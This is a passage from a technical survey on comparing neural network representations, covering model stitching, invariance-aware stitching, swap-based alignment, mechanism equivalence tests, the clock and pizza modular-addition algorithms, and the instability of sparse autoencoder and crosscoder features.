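*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that a stitch can succeed between models that represent very different information. Its first experiment used handwritten digits on colored backgrounds. One classifier had learned to recognize the digit regardless of color, and another had learned to recognize the color regardless of the digit. In the data used for stitching, each digit always had the same background color, so either cue gave the right answer. The digit classifier was 97.8 percent accurate by itself and 99.9 percent accurate when the color classifier's first layers replaced its own. By the usual criterion the two models are compatible, although one relies on shape and the other on color.

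Smith and colleagues used plain colored images with no digit in them, which ruled out the possibility that the color classifier's early layers were still passing on the shape of the digit. They trained a map from a color classifier into an ordinary digit classifier, so that each color had to come out as some digit. The digit classifier was 99.0 percent accurate on digits, and the stitched model was 100 percent accurate on colors at every layer they tried.

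They then removed the sender model. For each of ten classes, they drew a random vector, added noise to it to get 6,000 samples, and used the samples as activations. They could also stitch these successfully into the digit classifier. The table shows results for larger models, including a test with 1,000 clusters of noise and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is the baseline the stitched model had to reach.

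| Sender → receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before output layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.77 | 96.59 | 100 | 100 | 76.13 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) → birdsong | 15.40 | 25.00 | 75.60 | 88.40 | 77.98 |
| ImageNet → stylized ImageNet | 58.39 | 61.53 | 70.43 | 74.34 | 60.18 |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.61 | 17.60 | 45.45 | 49.17 | 76.13 |

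The birdsong model classifies spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, and the stylized model was trained on images whose texture doesn't reveal the class. The birdsong model passes only right before the output layer, where we would expect a linear classifier to do well anyway. The noise passes at block 3, which is harder to dismiss because much of the receiver comes after that block.

The map can do this because the classes form tight clusters. Suppose the sender represents red as (1, 0) and green as (0, 1), while the receiver expects the digit 0 at (5, 5) and the digit 1 at (5, −5). The matrix

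$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 5\\ 5 & -5\end{pmatrix}$$

sends red to 0 and green to 1. Swapping its columns sends red to 1 and green to 0 just as easily. The labels tell the map which cluster belongs where, so the clusters don't need to have anything else in common.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When Smith and colleagues widened the clusters of noise, which makes them harder to separate, accuracy on one digit classifier fell from 99.7 to 96.0 percent. Stitching a model to itself also worked, especially in later layers, when they shifted every label by one so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8.

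If a model stitched from the early layers of A and the later layers of B is more accurate than B, that isn't evidence that A has the better representation. Putting the early layers of a color-only classifier in front of the digit classifier's later layers raised the digit classifier's accuracy from 97.8 to 99.9 percent. The reverse stitch raised the color-only classifier's accuracy from 68.6 to 98.5 percent. If higher accuracy implied a better representation, each model's representation would have to be better than the other's. Stitching the digit classifier to itself also raised its accuracy, to 99.5 percent, so the stitching map improves the model as well as aligning representations.

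The noise result is less strange than it sounds, since the random vectors contain the class label by construction and any linear classifier could read it. The experiment also trains the map on a task that B never learned, unlike Bansal and colleagues' use of stitching. But the first experiment with colored digits stays within the usual setting and leads to the same conclusion. High accuracy shows that A's activations separate the classes in a form that the map and the rest of B can use.

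This shortcut may be less of a problem in language models, because a map that has to preserve B's probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens can't succeed just by moving a few clusters to the right places. Smith and colleagues tested only image models, so this is a guess. Stitching from an untrained copy of A would be a useful control, because they successfully stitched even some senders with random weights in a small image classifier.

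### Activations that B never produces

The first evidence of a problem with stitching came from connecting layers at different depths. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that a late layer of one small ResNet could feed a much earlier layer of another, and the stitched network would still have high accuracy. They suspected that the map was finding activations that happened to give similar results, without reproducing the ones the receiving network normally has at that depth.

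Balogh and Jelasity confirmed this with ten ResNets and ten small vision transformers, all trained on the CIFAR-10 photos. A reasonable measure should rate every layer as most similar to itself. It should also match corresponding layers between two training runs, as in the test by Kornblith and colleagues. The table shows how often each measure passed each of these tests.

| Method | Same layer, ResNet | Same layer, transformer | Corresponding layer, ResNet | Corresponding layer, transformer |
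|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task loss | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Error left after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

In the transformers, task loss matching rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself about three times out of four. Every method did poorly at finding corresponding layers in the transformers, so the last column is weak evidence about stitching in particular. The failures within a single network are more serious, because the identity map is a perfect solution when we stitch a layer to itself, and training started from that solution but moved away from it.

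Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to tell its normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detector could separate the stitched activations from model B's own almost perfectly, even where the stitched model was highly accurate. With direct matching, however, the stitched activations looked normal whenever the stitched model performed well.

They conclude that direct matching is the better basis for measuring similarity. They also checked it against linear probes, using the tests by Ding and colleagues, which require a score to be sensitive to lost information but not to the choice of random seed. Direct matching followed by a measurement of accuracy had rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98 with the differences in probe accuracy, and was often the best of the five measures.

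Balogh and Jelasity still accept failure under task loss matching as evidence that two layers are not similar, since this method gives the map every chance to succeed. Smith and colleagues disagree, because training may have failed to find a good map. In one of their experiments with noise, different starting points for the map gave accuracies between 40 and 80 percent. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, also lists the randomness of this training as a source of unstable results. A failed stitch is stronger evidence that the layers differ if the failure recurs from several starting points and the same procedure succeeds between two models known to be similar.

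### Testing what each model ignores

Direct matching keeps the map from producing strange activations, but it doesn't solve the problem with the colored digits. If color and digit always occur together, a map can still turn A's activation for red into B's ordinary activation for a 3. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) confirms that direct matching, too, rates models as similar in late layers even when they use different cues. Direct matching can also be too strict, because it penalizes differences in directions that B's later layers never use.

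Their solution is to train the map on inputs that A can't tell apart. For each training image $x$, they start from random noise and adjust it until they have an image $x'$ with nearly the same activation in A:

$$\frac{\lVert f_{\le i}(x') - f_{\le i}(x)\rVert}{\lVert f_{\le i}(x)\rVert} \le \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is a small tolerance. They train the map to reproduce B's response to $x'$, and then test it on real images.

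Suppose A uses only color, B uses only shape, and $x$ is a 3 on a red background. The new image $x'$ will be just as red, but it may not contain a 3, so B's response to it could be anything. The map learns to turn A's activation for red into that arbitrary response, and then gives the wrong answer for real images of a 3. If A and B use the same information, $x'$ keeps all the information B uses, and the map still works. The method requires B's responses as the training target, because B's response to $x'$ wouldn't matter if the target were the correct labels.

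Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched each of four models into the same CIFAR-10 classifier: the classifier itself, a copy trained from another seed, a model that learned its features without labels, and a model that relied on colored pixels added to its training images. With ordinary stitching, all four scored as highly similar to the classifier in the late layers. With the new method, similarity fell faster for each successive model, and for the last one it soon dropped to chance.

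The new method also made the map much less likely to use cues that were new to both models. Earlier work had found that ordinary classifiers stitch well with robust ones, which are trained to resist small malicious changes to an image. Under the stricter test, ordinary and robust models differed, and pairs of robust models were more similar than any other pairs.

A possible weakness is that the new images start as noise, and B never saw anything like them in training. Two models could respond differently to these images and still use the same cues in ordinary photos. Athanasiadis and colleagues checked that the new images preserve the class information in A, but this doesn't show how B's responses to them relate to its normal behavior. They also acknowledge that there is no ground truth for functional similarity, and that they tested only image classifiers. Text would need a different way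 to construct the inputs, because tokens can't change gradually.

### Similarity relative to the allowed maps

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give a more precise account of what a stitch measures. Usable information is the information that a restricted set of predictors can extract, and may be much less than an activation contains. Let $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ be the two models' activations, $Y$ the correct answer, $g$ the rest of B, and $\mathcal S$ the set of allowed maps. The usable information about $Y$ that B's activation adds to A's is

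$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_B\to Y\mid Z_A) = \min_{T\in\mathcal S}\mathrm{CE}\big(Y,\,g(T(Z_A))\big) - \mathrm{CE}\big(Y,\,g(Z_B)\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and $\mathcal V$ contains $g$ both with and without one of the maps in front. This is the loss of the best stitched model minus B's own loss. If it is zero, A's activation is as useful as B's for this task, given these maps. If the stitched model beats B, as it often did for Smith and colleagues, the difference is negative and we can't interpret it as an amount of missing information.

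Two models are therefore similar only with respect to a task and a set of maps. Almudévar and Ortega prove that adding maps to the set can raise but never lower the share of one representation that we can reconstruct from the other. In their experiments, affine maps always reconstructed more than rotations with a change of scale, which always reconstructed more than rotations alone.

A more detailed task makes the test stricter. Almudévar and Ortega compared image classifiers on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and on 20 broader groups of those classes. Similarity was almost always higher for the broad groups, since models could agree on them while separating the finer classes differently. The most detailed task is reconstructing the whole input. Two models that pass the test for this task are similar for every task that depends only on the input, provided that chaining two allowed maps always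 gives another allowed map.

Pairs of layers often stitched well even when a map could reconstruct little of one from the other, because they shared what the task required and differed in everything else. This fits Braun and colleagues' finding that linear networks can compute the same function with very different hidden layers. Insulla and colleagues prove a similar result in one direction, that high kernel alignment (the family of scores that includes CKA) limits the stitching error, provided that B's later layers don't amplify small differences too much.

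Stitching can also succeed in one direction and fail in the other. A later layer may have discarded information that an earlier one still contains, so no map from the later layer can recover it. Almudévar and Ortega therefore stitch both ways and report the lower score. With accuracy ratios of 0.99 from A to B and 0.40 from B to A, the similarity is 0.40.

On this account, the experiments with noise and color are no longer paradoxical. The color classifier and the digit classifier carry the same information about the label on images where color and digit always agree, so stitching succeeded in both directions and didn't separate them. To tell them apart, we need inputs where the two cues disagree, or a test that changes one piece of information and leaves the rest unchanged.

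### Swapping one variable between models

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) introduces a test of this second kind, with the same name as the paper. Ordinary stitching replaces B's entire activation, so the map only has to produce one activation that works for each answer. Grant's method replaces only the part that encodes a chosen variable, and B has to combine it with the rest of its activation.

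The test tasks involve counting. A model reads between 1 and 20 object tokens and then a trigger token. It then has to produce one response token for each object token. Suppose model A has counted 8 objects and model B has counted 5. If we move the count from A to B, B should produce 8 response tokens.

Each model gets its own rotation $Q$ (with an overall scale), which is meant to collect the count in the first few coordinates. For activations $h_A$ and $h_B$ of equal width, the swap is

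$$h_B' = Q_B^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\big),$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to replace and zeros elsewhere. If the rotated activations are (8, −2) in A and (5, 0.3) in B, and the first coordinate is the count, B continues with (8, 0.3).

Training adjusts the rotations so that each swap has the predicted effect. It uses swaps between models in both directions and swaps between two activations of the same model. The swaps within a model push the rotations to separate the count from irrelevant activity. The score is the share of new swaps after which the model produces exactly the predicted responses, measured in the direction where that share is lowest. Comparing $n$ models takes $n$ rotations, whereas stitching every pair in both directions takes $n(n-1)$ maps.

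Grant compared the methods on pairs of GRUs, an older kind of network that updates a single state as it reads. Stitching worked almost perfectly even with a rank-2 matrix, while swapping needed about four dimensions to transfer the behavior. Grant also shows algebraically that a stitching map can use directions that don't affect A's behavior. Swapping avoids this as long as the rotations separate those directions properly.

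The method also detected a difference between a GRU and a small transformer. Their hidden states scored fairly high on CKA and RSA, but swaps between them mostly failed. Earlier work had found that transformers recompute the count from the whole sequence at every step, so changing the state at one position doesn't change the count that the next step uses. The failed swaps therefore show only that the transformer doesn't use a representation of the count in the same way at that place, and it may still represent the count.

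Two models can also encode the same variable differently because they learned different tasks. Grant trained some GRUs to give the count modulo 4 and others to round it to the nearest multiple of 3. Within each model, Grant could find and change a single numeric variable, but moving it to a model trained on a different task worked less well. This result is more specific than a low CKA because we know which variable transferred less well.

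Grant also applied the method to copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned to be toxic or nontoxic. Swapping activations worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a nontoxic model, but pairs of nontoxic models showed no significant advantage. It's too early to use this as a test for misaligned models. The method also doesn't guarantee that a swap excludes all irrelevant activity.

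### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Before swapping, we have to say which variable the models might share. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two models use the same algorithm without having to specify the algorithm. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all these models, so Sun and Toneva sample some by changing parts of a network that don't affect the behavior in question.

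Their algorithm, Congruity, compares models A and B as follows:

1. Create a variant of A that keeps its mechanism, and likewise for B.
2. Measure how well a linear map relates A's activations to those of its own variant, and how well one relates them to B's.
3. Give one point if A is at least as close to its own variant as to B. Do the same with the roles reversed.
4. Repeat this $n$ times, add up the points to get $s$, and report $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

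If the models share a mechanism, B should be as close to A as A's own variants are. Each comparison is then equally likely to go either way, so $s$ is about $n$ and the score is about 1. If the variants are always closer to A than B is, $s$ is $2n$ and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, and built them into transformers by hand. Four algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each, all at least 96 percent accurate. Models with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

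They then used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to," which a model should complete with "Mary." Other researchers had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this and Pythia models another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study the 160-million-parameter Pythia and apply their interpretation to the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

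This second test is less conclusive than the first. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in much more than this circuit, and any general difference between the families would also make their activations harder to relate. Testing two families that use the same circuit would help. The method also requires some interpretation, because we have to know which components belong to the circuit before we can safely change the others.

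The result also depends on how detailed the interpretation is. If it is only "gives the right answer," all accurate models are equivalent, and comparing their activations adds nothing. Sun and Toneva also cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that has the same consequence as an unrestricted stitching map. If we allow arbitrary maps between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, then under mild assumptions any network counts as an implementation of that algorithm.

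### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition, such as 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock, is the best-known example of a task that networks can solve with either of two mechanisms. Earlier work found networks that use the "clock" algorithm, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes similar networks that use a different one, the "pizza."

Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The clock algorithm adds the angles, which gives 420 degrees, or 60 after a full turn, and this is the position of 2. It takes multiplication to do this with coordinates, because

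$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which requires only an average. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies at 210 degrees, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 lies exactly opposite, at 30 degrees. Both pairs add up to 2. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through these two points and the center, so the algorithm only has to recognize the line, as if cutting a pizza into opposite slices.

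The midpoint of 8 and 2 is the center itself, which lies on every line and therefore doesn't identify the sum. The pizza algorithm is less certain the closer two numbers are to being opposite. In idealized form, with $w$ as the angle between neighboring numbers, the two algorithms give a possible answer $c$ the scores

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

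Only the pizza algorithm's scores depend on the difference $a-b$. Trained networks reduce the uncertainty by placing the numbers on several circles with different spacing. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports that networks often run several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and that small changes in width or attention strength can switch a network from one algorithm to the other.

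We would expect stitching to miss this difference in late layers, because once both networks have grouped the pairs by their sum, a map only needs to match the groups. Moving the finished sum from one network to the other should succeed for the same reason. To detect the difference, a swap would have to target the step before the sum, where one network has a product and the other a midpoint, so we would have to suspect the difference before testing for it.

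Later work questions whether the two algorithms are different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify, for example, a number from 0 to 11 by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The networks add modulo 59, which is prime, so they can only split the problem approximately. For example, one group of neurons in a pizza network repeats its response about every 59/15 = 3.93 numbers, so a neuron that responds strongly to $a$ also responds strongly to $a+4$ and $a-4$. Each group narrows down the possible answers, and the correct sum is the one consistent with all the groups.

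Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that both architectures implement the same algorithm. They treat all the neurons behind one representation as a single object and compare the shapes of these objects across hundreds of circuits. By their analysis, the shapes are topologically and geometrically equivalent. If they are right, the standard example of two mechanisms for one task is really two descriptions of one mechanism. But only the pizza algorithm's idealized formula predicts lower confidence when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Anyone who claims that two such networks work the same way should therefore say whether the claim covers their confidence or only their answers.

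## Matching features between layers, training runs and architectures

We need a list of each model's features before we can claim that two models share a feature or that one lacks it. These lists usually come from sparse autoencoders, and two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model produce different lists.

### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 entries and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries one to one, once by their decoder directions (what an entry writes) and once by their encoder directions (what it responds to). They counted an entry as a shared feature if it had the same partner in both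 pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 percent of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 entries on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted quite accurately which texts would activate it. The feature matched to it in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of about 0.10, responded to single characters inside longer words. Training more SAEs reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

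A missing feature could mean that the second SAE does not cover that part of activation space, or that it covers it with different axes. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which. They trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and counted, for each feature, how many other runs contained a decoder direction whose cosine with that feature's own was at least 0.7. About 52 percent of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the criterion is looser because it leaves out the encoder, and the layer is different.

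Removing the unstable features affected the model's loss much less than removing the stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are rarer. As a group, however, the unstable features were reproducible, in that the subspace they spanned in one run also fitted the unstable features of the other runs well.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by simulating 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing. Because so many directions shared two dimensions, each run divided the plane differently. *Convergent Learning* found something similar for neurons. The simulation doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

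The share of unstable features also depends on the type of SAE. SAEs that keep the 64 largest strengths had 9.8 percent unstable features and explained 89 percent of the variance. Those trained with the older L1 penalty on the sum of the strengths had only 0.3 percent unstable features but explained 83 percent. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8 percent, where it leveled off. When GPT-2 was given random weights, the stable features mostly disappeared, although automatic explanations of the SAE's entries could still score well. Retraining with another seed therefore reveals a failure that can go unnoticed when reading the explanations.

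### Larger dictionaries split and combine features

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 entries. They inserted single features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller SAE had been missing information that the feature added. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, so the inserted feature duplicated it.

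They found many features of both kinds, so small dictionaries are incomplete, but large ones also use entries for things that small ones already cover. Some of these entries come from one feature splitting into several. In earlier work they cite, a feature for base64 text (data written as letters and digits) became three features in a larger SAE, one of them just for the digits.

Other entries combine features. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can use six entries, one for each color and one for each shape, while a larger SAE trained on the same network can use nine, one for each pair. The sparsity penalty favors the nine pair entries. If "blue" is the direction (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), a blue square has the activation (1, 1). Two entries with strength 1 rebuild it at an L1 penalty of 2. A single "blue square" entry along the diagonal rebuilds it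 with strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split an entry for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist," "Germany" and "famous person." They suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### What "absent in model B" can mean

Suppose an SAE on model A has an entry for blue squares, and an SAE on model B has no counterpart. There are at least four possible reasons:

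- Another SAE on B, with a different seed, would have found it.
- B's SAE has separate entries for "blue" and "square."
- B's SAE covers the same subspace with other axes.
- B's activations don't separate blue squares from everything else, at least not linearly.

Only the last of these is about model B. We can test it by training a linear probe for blue squares on B's activations, without any dictionary. For claims about many features at once, the right baseline is a second SAE trained on model A. If 58 percent of A's features have no counterpart in that second SAE, finding that 60 percent are missing from B is hardly evidence that the models differ.

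### Directions, activations and effects

There are three common ways to decide whether two entries are the same feature.

We can compare two features by their directions if both directions are in the same coordinate system. This holds for two SAEs trained on the same layer and, to a good approximation, for a base model and its fine-tune. We can't infer anything from the cosine alone when the models were trained separately, because rotating one model's residual stream can change the cosine without changing that model's outputs.

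We can also run the same texts through both models and correlate the activations of the two features. This works without a shared frame, but the result depends on the texts. If all the accented letters are in French documents, a feature for accents and a feature for French will be hard to tell apart.

Finally, we can remove or amplify each feature and compare the effects on the output. This comparison is the most relevant one when we plan to intervene on a model, but it takes the most computation. Two features that respond to different inputs can also have the same effect, for example if both make the word "the" more likely.

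The criteria can disagree even when the frame is shared. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs with different seeds on the same layers of two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and paired their features by direction. Li then removed a feature from a layer and, in a separate run, removed its partner. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the resulting changes in the model's output, the error of the pair is

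$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert \delta_2-\delta_1\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta_1\rVert^2},$$

summed over 500 images. Li counted a removal as carrying over if this error was at most 0.25. Depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary, 12 to 70 percent of the pairs passed. When Li shuffled the partners, none did.

Most failures are already visible at the layer where we remove the feature. There, the same error works out to

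$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the features' strengths across all image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two features with identical directions and equal overall strength still have an error of 0.4 if $\rho$ is 0.8, because they are active in partly different places.

The formula also shows that the cosine cutoff of 0.7 used in many studies is lenient. With the best possible $r$, the error at this layer is $1-(c\rho)^2$, which can't fall below 0.51 at that cosine, however well the activations agree. Li's fitted rule for predicting success from directions alone required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96. That rule was wrong for at most 3.4 percent of the pairs in any setting, compared with at most 1.3 percent for a rule based on the error at the layer.

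Features that activate on similar text can also have different effects on the model's output. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched for SAE features that represent given concepts, including the Portuguese language. Many of the features they submitted were much more active on Portuguese text than on other text. Three agents found a feature that made the model answer in fluent Portuguese when researchers amplified it. The features from four other agents had no such effect on any of the six prompts shown. These features may detect Portuguese without helping to produce it.

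### Matching SAE features from layer to layer

The layers of one model share a residual stream, so we can match their features by direction without running any text. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) does this for SAEs on successive layers. It tests the matches by skipping a layer and using the matched features to approximate the activations the layer would have produced. The results depend on how many features are active per token. With too few, the SAEs can't reconstruct the activations well, and with more than about 100, matching them all correctly becomes harder.

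The matches may look better than they should. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers that every SAE in it had started from the same random seed. Entry 300 therefore began with the same random numbers at every layer, which probably helped the SAEs end up with similar dictionaries. We could check this by repeating the matching on SAEs trained with a different seed for each layer.

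Seed dependence also makes it harder to conclude that a feature with no match has disappeared. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the GPT-2 features with a match in the next layer were mostly stable ones. A feature that SAEs find only occasionally may still be present in the next layer even if it has no match there.

Matching by direction fails for a feature that keeps its meaning but changes direction from layer to layer. To follow such features, we need to match by activation.

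### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder for this purpose. It treats a feature as the same across layers if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction changes. For one token, it works as follows:

1. Collect the activation $a^l$ at every layer $l$.
2. Multiply each by that layer's own encoder matrix, add the results, and apply ReLU. This gives one list of strengths for all layers, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}a^l + b\big)$.
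3. Rebuild every layer from this list with its own decoder, $\hat a^l = W^l_{\text{dec}}f + b^l$.

Training minimizes

$$\sum_l \lVert a^l-\hat a^l\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_l\lVert d_i^l\rVert,$$

where $d_i^l$ is column $i$ of layer $l$'s decoder, the direction of feature $i$ at that layer. Its length shows how strongly the feature is present there. If a feature points along (1, 0) at layer 3 and along (0, 1) at layer 4, matching by direction gives a cosine of 0, while a crosscoder can represent both with a single entry.

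To compare models instead of layers, we let $l$ stand for the model. Each model has its own encoder and decoder matrices, so the models can differ in width. If we rotate one model's activations, its encoder and decoder can absorb the rotation without changing the strengths, the lengths or the loss.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded gradually before and after it. The features' directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the feature was strong. This drift supports matching features by activation. Crosscoders made better use of each dictionary entry than separate SAEs did, but they needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

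The same method can follow features through training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies crosscoders to language model checkpoints and finds that features that detect word fragments fade while ones that detect grammar appear and grow stronger. For example, a feature for the fragment "-ans," as in "vans," mattered most at the earliest of three checkpoints and least at the last.

### What fine-tuning seems to add

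Crosscoders have an obvious use in finding out what fine-tuning has added to a model. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they compared the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors, the features fell into three clear groups: shared, base-only and fine-tuned-only. The last two groups each had between 4,000 and 5,000 features, most of which were hard to interpret.

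Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, suspected that many such features are not exclusive at all. They used the norm difference

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right),$$

which is 1 if the feature has no direction in the base model and 0.5 if both directions are equally long. They called a feature "chat-only" if the value was above 0.9.

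One problem with this measure is that it changes under a symmetry of the residual stream. If we multiply everything the chat model writes to its stream by 10, its outputs stay practically the same. But a shared feature whose decoder vectors had length 1 in both models would then need length 10 in the chat model, which gives a $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ of 0.95. The two models' activations therefore need the same overall scale before training.

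The sparsity penalty causes two further problems, which normalization doesn't solve. Minder and colleagues call one of them Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 0.4 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, and $\lambda$ is 1. For each model, the crosscoder chooses the reconstructed strength $n$ that minimizes

$$(s-n)^2+\lambda n,$$

where $s$ is the true strength. The solution is $n = s-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. The chat model gets 0.5 and the base model gets 0. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at 40 percent of the strength.

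In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate entries for the base and chat models ("latent" is another word for a dictionary entry). The L1 penalty is $1+1=2$ for one shared entry with strength 1 and two decoder vectors of length 1. It is also 2 for a base-only entry and a chat-only entry, each with strength 1 and one decoder vector of length 1. The two options reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared entry.

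### Latent Scaling and BatchTopK

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues propose a check called Latent Scaling. It takes the chat direction of a supposedly exclusive feature and asks how much of it we would need to explain the activations $h^m$ of each model $m$:

$$\beta^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)\,d^{\text{chat}} - h^m(x)\rVert^2.$$

The ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 for a truly chat-specific feature and near 1 for one that is equally strong in both models. In the shrinkage example it is 0.4. Using the chat model's direction to look for a feature in the base model assumes that the two models share a frame, a reasonable assumption when one is fine-tuned from the other.

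The check can also distinguish the two problems, because Minder and colleagues compute the ratio separately for the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it fails to reconstruct. The missing concept is in the unreconstructed part after Complete Shrinkage, but in the reconstruction after Latent Decoupling, where other entries represent it.

A crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version classified 3,176 features as chat-only. Most of them failed the check, which required a ratio below 0.2 for the unreconstructed part and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. These cutoffs are conventions, but a crosscoder trained with BatchTopK had more features that passed than the L1 crosscoder at every cutoff tried.

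BatchTopK drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the largest strengths in each batch of tokens, after weighting them by the lengths of the decoder vectors. A shared concept takes up one of these limited places if it has a single entry and two if it has separate entries, so separate entries are wasteful. Dropping the penalty also removes the pressure to shrink a weak base direction to zero.

Minder and colleagues confirmed the difference with an experiment on the models' behavior. They added the contributions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer this brought the predictions to those of the unmodified chat model. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, the top half closed 50 percent of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, and the bottom half closed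 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ didn't identify the features that mattered, but Latent Scaling did.

Many of the BatchTopK features are easy to interpret. One activates strongly on the question "When were you scared?" and much less on the same question about people in general. Another activates when the user says something false. About 40 percent of the chat-only features are mainly active on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

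Over complete responses, even the better crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat activations closed slightly less of the gap than the part it failed to reconstruct. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old concept that now responds to new situations.

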